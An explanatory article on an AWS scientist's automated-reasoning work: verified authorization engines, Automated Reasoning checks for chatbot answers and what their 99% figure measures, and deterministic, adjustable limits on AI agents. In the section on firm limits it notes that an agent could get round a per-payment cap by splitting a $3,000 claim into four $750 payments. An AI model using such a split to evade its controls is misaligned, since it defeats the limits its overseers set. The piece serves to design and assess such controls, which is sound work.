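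Cedar skips any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If a misspelled attribute causes an error in a policy that forbids something, Cedar ignores the prohibition and may allow the request. A developer who runs the validator first will catch the misspelling.

These proofs don't cover the Rust code directly, so the team generates millions of random policies and requests, runs them through both the model and the Rust code, and checks whether the results differ. Each test runs for six hours a day. For parts with no model, such as the parser, the team tests properties of the Rust code.

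Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing found 21 more bugs across the system. Eight were in parsing and formatting, and ten were disagreements between the model and the Rust code. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the model, which in one case rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another case, the model and the Rust code measured the length of a string differently, and the team dropped the string-length feature after deciding it would confuse users.

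The testing also missed at least nine bugs, all since fixed. One was the endless loop in the validator, which random inputs were extremely unlikely to trigger. Another was in the Rust version of "in," the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. Many permissions depend on that operator. The proofs about the Lean model could not have caught a mistake in the Rust code, and the random tests never produced an input that exposed it. This is good evidence for using proofs and tests together, and for expecting both to miss some bugs.

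Rungta is one of 15 authors on the paper about the language and one of 13 on the paper about how the team built it. Both papers list their authors alphabetically. Emina Torlak and Michael Hicks co-wrote both papers and also worked with her on the verified engine for AWS as a whole.

### Replacing the AWS authorization engine

Cedar was new, so its designers could still change its behavior. The main AWS authorization engine was about 15 years old, and customers depended on its exact behavior, including its oddities. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a four-year effort to build a replacement intended to make the same decisions faster.

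The team wrote a new engine in Dafny rather than try to verify the old one, which was in Java. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, an HCSS talk abstract, describes the steps as specifying authorization at a high level, implementing it efficiently and proving properties of the implementation. A compiler then turned the Dafny code into Java. The team made sure this Java was readable, partly so engineers could debug it and partly to win colleagues' trust.

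The team relied on testing to make sure that the new engine behaved like the old one. They compared the two throughout development, including by shadow testing, in which a new system processes copies of real requests without affecting the outcome. Before deployment, they compared 10^15 production samples. At a billion requests a second, that is less than 12 days of traffic, so the samples could have lacked a kind of request that occurs only at the end of the year.

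AWS deployed the engine in 2024, and Chakarov and colleagues reported no incidents and a threefold improvement in performance. A summary of a talk AWS gave at a conference that year gives the improvement as 65%. Cutting the running time by 65% would make the engine about 2.9 times as fast, so the two figures probably describe the same result. The proof let the engineers optimize the code with less fear of accidentally changing a decision, though it didn't make the code faster by itself.

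### What the proofs leave open

The first weakness is that people have to choose the specification. For example, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova classifies a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that allows slightly fewer addresses passes this part of the check, even if its owner meant to admit only one office.

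*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025), which Rungta co-wrote with six others, points out that earlier work modeled individual policies, while a real engine combines several types that interact. A bucket's policy may allow a request that another policy blocks, so a check can be correct about one policy without showing whether the request will be allowed. The paper introduces IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool that analyzes the policies in combination.

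The proofs do not cover other parts of the system. Amazon Science's *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning* notes that a proof usually covers one layer, such as the source code, and assumes that the compiler and the processor work correctly. It concludes that "testing will never be fully replaced." Cedar also bases its decisions on data from the application, so if the application names the wrong owner for a file, Cedar will correctly apply the policy to the wrong person. Nor does a proof about permissions protect against someone who steals an authorized user's password.

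Nearly all the evidence that these systems work in practice comes from Amazon, whose employees built them, chose what to measure and wrote most of the papers. Peer reviewers can judge the methods, but outsiders can't repeat the tests behind the largest figures because they have no access to the production traffic. Cedar is easier to check because AWS has published its Lean model, Rust code and tests. Anyone can rerun the proofs, which took about three minutes in 2024, or look for bugs that the random tests missed.

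## What she has said about checking generative AI and AI agents

Rungta has made most of her public remarks on AI at AWS's re:Invent conference. At the 2019 conference, she told SiliconANGLE that machine learning and automated reasoning were "sister fields but on the opposite ends of the spectrum." She explained that a machine learning system learns rules from large amounts of data, while automated reasoning uses rules that people already know and have encoded.

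She was talking about Access Analyzer, and the distinction fits it well because AWS wrote the policy language and knows what each statement means. It fits a chatbot less well because the chatbot's answers are in ordinary language and the rules for them are usually in an ordinary document, such as a refund policy. A person or a program has to translate both into logic before a solver can compare them.

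### Her account in 2024

On December 3, 2024, AWS announced a preview of Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that translates a chatbot's answer into logic and tests it against rules drawn from a document. That week at re:Invent, Rungta gave an interview that appeared in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024). She described the models behind automated reasoning as sets of rules about "what's true of the system" and stressed how different they are from large language models.

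She attributed the technique's limited use to its cost, which came mainly from developing and testing the rules and much less from computing. Adopters need experts in both automated reasoning and the subject the rules cover, and they must work out how the rules interact with their surroundings. "You don't have the rules of the entire world," she said. She expected the work to become cheaper as some language models got smaller and better tuned to particular subjects. Byron Cook, her co-author on several AWS papers, later gave a different reason for optimism in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026). He said language models train on the output of proof tools such as Lean and can make those tools much easier to use.

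In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. Rungta's remarks support a narrower claim, that a response agrees with a set of rules, which may be wrong. It is unclear whether she helped build the feature. The interview doesn't credit her with it, and she is not an author of the AWS paper that describes it. The journalist, not Rungta, predicts in the article that supervisor agents may use automated reasoning to oversee other agents.

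### From a document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues explain the checks in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* using a park's admission policy. Entry costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each, in multiples of five. Each credit covers $1 of the fee, up to half of it, but using credits cuts the senior discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

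1. **Document to rules.** A language model translates the policy, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules. One rule says that if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. The software merges variables that mean the same thing, and people can then inspect, test and correct the rules.
2. **Answer to logic.** Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (the visitor can't enter). A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three have to agree, or the result is "translation ambiguous."
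3. **Verdict.** The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If the premises are consistent with the rules and no such case exists, the answer is "valid." If the conclusion can never be true, the answer is "invalid." If it could go either way, the result is "satisfiable."

Without credits, the senior pays $22.50 plus the $10 fee, for a total of $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the fee is $38.125. The senior can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. The verdict is therefore "satisfiable," and the solver gives one example of each outcome. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer when the researchers asked them to judge it.

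According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only return findings and don't block a bad answer, so the customer's application has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

### What the 99% figure measures

AWS released the checks in August 2025 and claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

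The figure probably refers to what An and colleagues call soundness. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had reported soundness above 99% in the first version of the same paper, three months after the launch. The definition is:

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The researchers tested 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 correct and 186 incorrect. They checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The checks approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. Dividing 10 by 1,689 gives an error rate of 0.6%, and so a soundness of 99.4%. Dividing by the 179 approvals instead gives 5.6%, or about one wrong approval in 18.

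The checks also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%, so the phrase "detecting correct responses" is misleading if taken literally. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%. A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure favors checks that withhold approval.

They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. A chatbot can revise an answer that fails, or pass it to a person. This makes sense for a bank, where wrongly promising a customer a 0% interest rate does more harm than a delay. But staff save little time if the system sends them most of the correct answers as well.

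The researchers also compared the checks with language models that judged the answers directly, and with LINC, an earlier system that translates text into logic.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, three translations agreeing | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
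| Three language-model judges agreeing | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One judge with extra time to reason | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

Much of the checks' lead over the judges comes from approving fewer answers. If the single judge had approved only 179 answers with the same share of mistakes, it would have made about 13 wrong approvals and had a soundness of 99.2%. LINC was the most cautious and failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases.

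The checks were at a disadvantage in the test because nobody had corrected the rules first. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, after people spent several hours revising the rules, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. This supports Rungta's point about where the effort lies. The study was small, though, with 62 test cases, and the team held back only about a third of them while revising the rules. Each check also added a noticeable delay, taking 5 to 15 seconds on average.

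The checks' explanations also helped a language model improve its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers marked valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The same checks determined which answers were valid, so some of that gain could come from wrong approvals. The researchers made the incorrect answers in the main test mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and acknowledged that real chatbots may make different kinds of mistakes.

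### Errors a perfect solver can't catch

The solver compares one translation with another, so it can give a logically valid answer to the wrong question. Cook gave an example in Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*. An employer offers a benefit to anyone with a contract for at least 20% of full-time work, and an employee reports spending "20% of my time at work." This could describe the contract or the time the employee actually works. If the three translations differ, the application can prompt the employee to clarify. If all three models produce the same wrong translation, the match gives full confidence, and the solver proves that someone without the required contract qualifies.

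Errors in the rules are just as serious. The airline's policy first denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later listed exceptions. The first translation didn't connect the exceptions to the general rule. When someone asked about being denied boarding, the checks marked the correct answer "impossible" because two rules contradicted each other. The contradiction made the mistake easy to find. If the translation had left out the exception, the checks would have rejected the correct answer with no contradiction to reveal the error.

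In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced a tool for customers who often get ambiguous translations. The tool rewrites variable descriptions so that the models are less likely to disagree. This should reduce the number of answers held back, but it can't show that the agreed translation is correct.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a correct translation can leave readers with a false impression. For example, if an airline refunds everyone on a canceled flight, it follows that some passengers on canceled flights get refunds. But a passenger who read only that some get refunds would probably conclude that others don't. Chan and colleagues propose using language models to look for such misleading conclusions,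 since the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

Cook also pointed out that people disagree about what rules mean and often change the rules. An AWS scientist wrote in Fortune (2025) that the method applies only to subjects where people can define what is true, such as eligibility for family medical leave, and doubted that anyone could write down rules for what makes a song good. Rungta had said something similar the year before about not having the rules of the entire world.

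### Her case for proactive security

By re:Invent 2025, Rungta was talking more about AI agents and AI-generated code. Her remarks to MENA TECH closely match those in Geronimo (2025), *Why enterprise security must anticipate, not chase*, so both articles probably draw on the same conversation. She said "there's no way humans can keep up," arguing that security teams were already overstretched and that coding assistants had made the problem worse by producing so much more code.

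Rungta said that about 80% of security spending goes to reacting to attacks and other incidents, and she wanted to reverse that 80/20 split in favor of prevention. Neither article gives a source for the figure. It would also depend on how spending is classified, since a company might buy the same monitoring software to prevent attacks and to investigate them, so it is best treated as her rough estimate. Her argument for finding mistakes earlier doesn't depend on the exact number, but setting a spending target would require evidence of what each kind of work prevents.

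She compared the arrival of agents to that of computers, which people feared would leave everyone jobless but which created new industries. She also suggested that agents could help developers comply with regulations. A developer building a financial app for Greece could ask an agent which rules apply, and the agent could turn them into technical controls and keep checking the app against them. The agent would face the same problem of translating prose into rules, made harder because regulations vary from country to country.

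Rungta compared the state of AI to the early internet and expected some companies and investments to fail. She thought the larger gains would come in areas such as chemistry and advanced manufacturing.

### The Security Agent demonstration

AWS launched a preview of AWS Security Agent on December 2, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out Security Agent and strengthens GuardDuty and Security Hub* (2025). Rungta demonstrated it in a conference talk the next day. This account uses a machine-made transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025* with a warning that it may contain errors, so her exact words are uncertain.

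She distinguished between intentions, which people have to remember and enforce, and mechanisms, which work without anyone remembering them. The painted lines on a freeway are an intention, and concrete barriers are a mechanism. Block Public Access is a mechanism once it is on, but a team building a new AWS service might not know that the service needs to support it. The requirement is somewhere in the company's documents, among many others that don't apply to that service.

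In the demonstration, Security Agent compared a design document for a fictional service with a list of security requirements. It took less than a minute and sorted them like this:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 11 |
| Compliant | 5 |
| More information needed | 2 |
| Not compliant | 1 |

The failure was the missing support for Block Public Access, which the team could now fix before writing any code.

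Her other example was Daffodil, an internal AWS library that helps teams connect their services to IAM. Rungta said that Daffodil is mathematically proven correct, but that the proof doesn't help a team that doesn't know the library exists. Design documents rarely mention something so routine, so the agent also reviews code. It flagged a proposed change that didn't use Daffodil and explained how to fix it.

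This is a good use for a language model, because the task is to find the relevant requirement in many documents and a person can check the result. But the demonstration included only a couple of chosen examples and no rate of missed problems or false alarms. The agent's reviews aren't proofs, even when they recommend a library that has one.

The agent also falls short of the concrete barrier in Rungta's comparison, because developers can ignore its automatic reviews. She told Geronimo that it "gives recommendations, and it's up to the end user to implement them." AWS deliberately limited the agent because people tend to turn off tools that interrupt them too often. Rungta expected it to take on more as people came to trust it, with humans still involved.

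### Firm limits that people can adjust

Rungta wanted "soft but deterministic" limits on agents that act on their own. In her example, an agent can approve small insurance claims by itself, while a person reviews any claim above a set amount. The limit is deterministic because the same claim always gets the same decision, whatever the language model produces. It is soft because the company can raise or lower the amount as it learns how well the agent performs.

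If the limit were $1,000, a solver could prove that the policy never lets the agent approve a larger claim alone. People would still have to decide whether $1,000 was sensible and think about ways around the limit. If the rule applied to each payment separately, an agent could settle a $3,000 loss in four payments of $750 without breaking it.

Rungta conceded that nobody has to use controls like these. She told Geronimo that a developer could still build a system whose authorization decisions are unpredictable: "Nothing physically stops that." She hoped that customers would refuse to connect to such systems, much as people came to avoid websites without valid security certificates. Web browsers brought about much of that change by warning users away, and someone would need to do the same for agents. Using a good policy language also wouldn't show that a company had written good policies,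 just as a certificate doesn't show that a website is honest.

### Continuum and Greenlight

AWS has since made Security Agent part of AWS Continuum, a broader security service that it introduced at its New York summit in 2026. AWS lists Continuum's tools for code vulnerabilities and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as generally available. Others, including one that finds the AI agents a company is running, are still in preview. Continuum goes further than the recommendations Rungta described in 2025. It can write fixes and propose them to developers, and AWS advertises automatic responses to active attacks within limits the customer sets.

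AWS later reported that Security Agent had exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. This is an impressive result for penetration testing, but customers can infer little from it about the design and code reviews that Rungta demonstrated.

AWS Greenlight, launched in preview in December 2026, is closer to her idea of firm but adjustable limits. As Pogorelec explains, it blocks an agent from using any tool or network destination that the customer hasn't allowed. A language model drafts rules from the customer's documents and records, and automated reasoning checks for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a rule, the customer can see which past actions it would have blocked. Approved rules run outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change them.

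Greenlight should avoid one weakness of Automated Reasoning checks, the need for a language model to translate what is being checked. A request to use a tool already has a fixed structure, with named fields such as an amount or an account. The rules still begin as prose, however, and a person has to notice if the draft is wrong.

Pogorelec doesn't mention Rungta, so Greenlight's resemblance to her ideas isn't evidence that she worked on it. She had told MENA TECH that Cedar would support a policy engine for AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. S&P Global (2026) reported that AgentCore's policy feature, then in preview, turned customers' instructions into Cedar. Greenlight can send its approved rules to AgentCore, but that shows only that the products are connected.

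Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued for Greenlight by saying that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 steps has about a 35% chance of completing them all correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule, so an agent could still book a permitted flight on the wrong day. If half the errors broke rules, and the agent recovered every time Greenlight blocked one, its chance of success would rise to about 61%.
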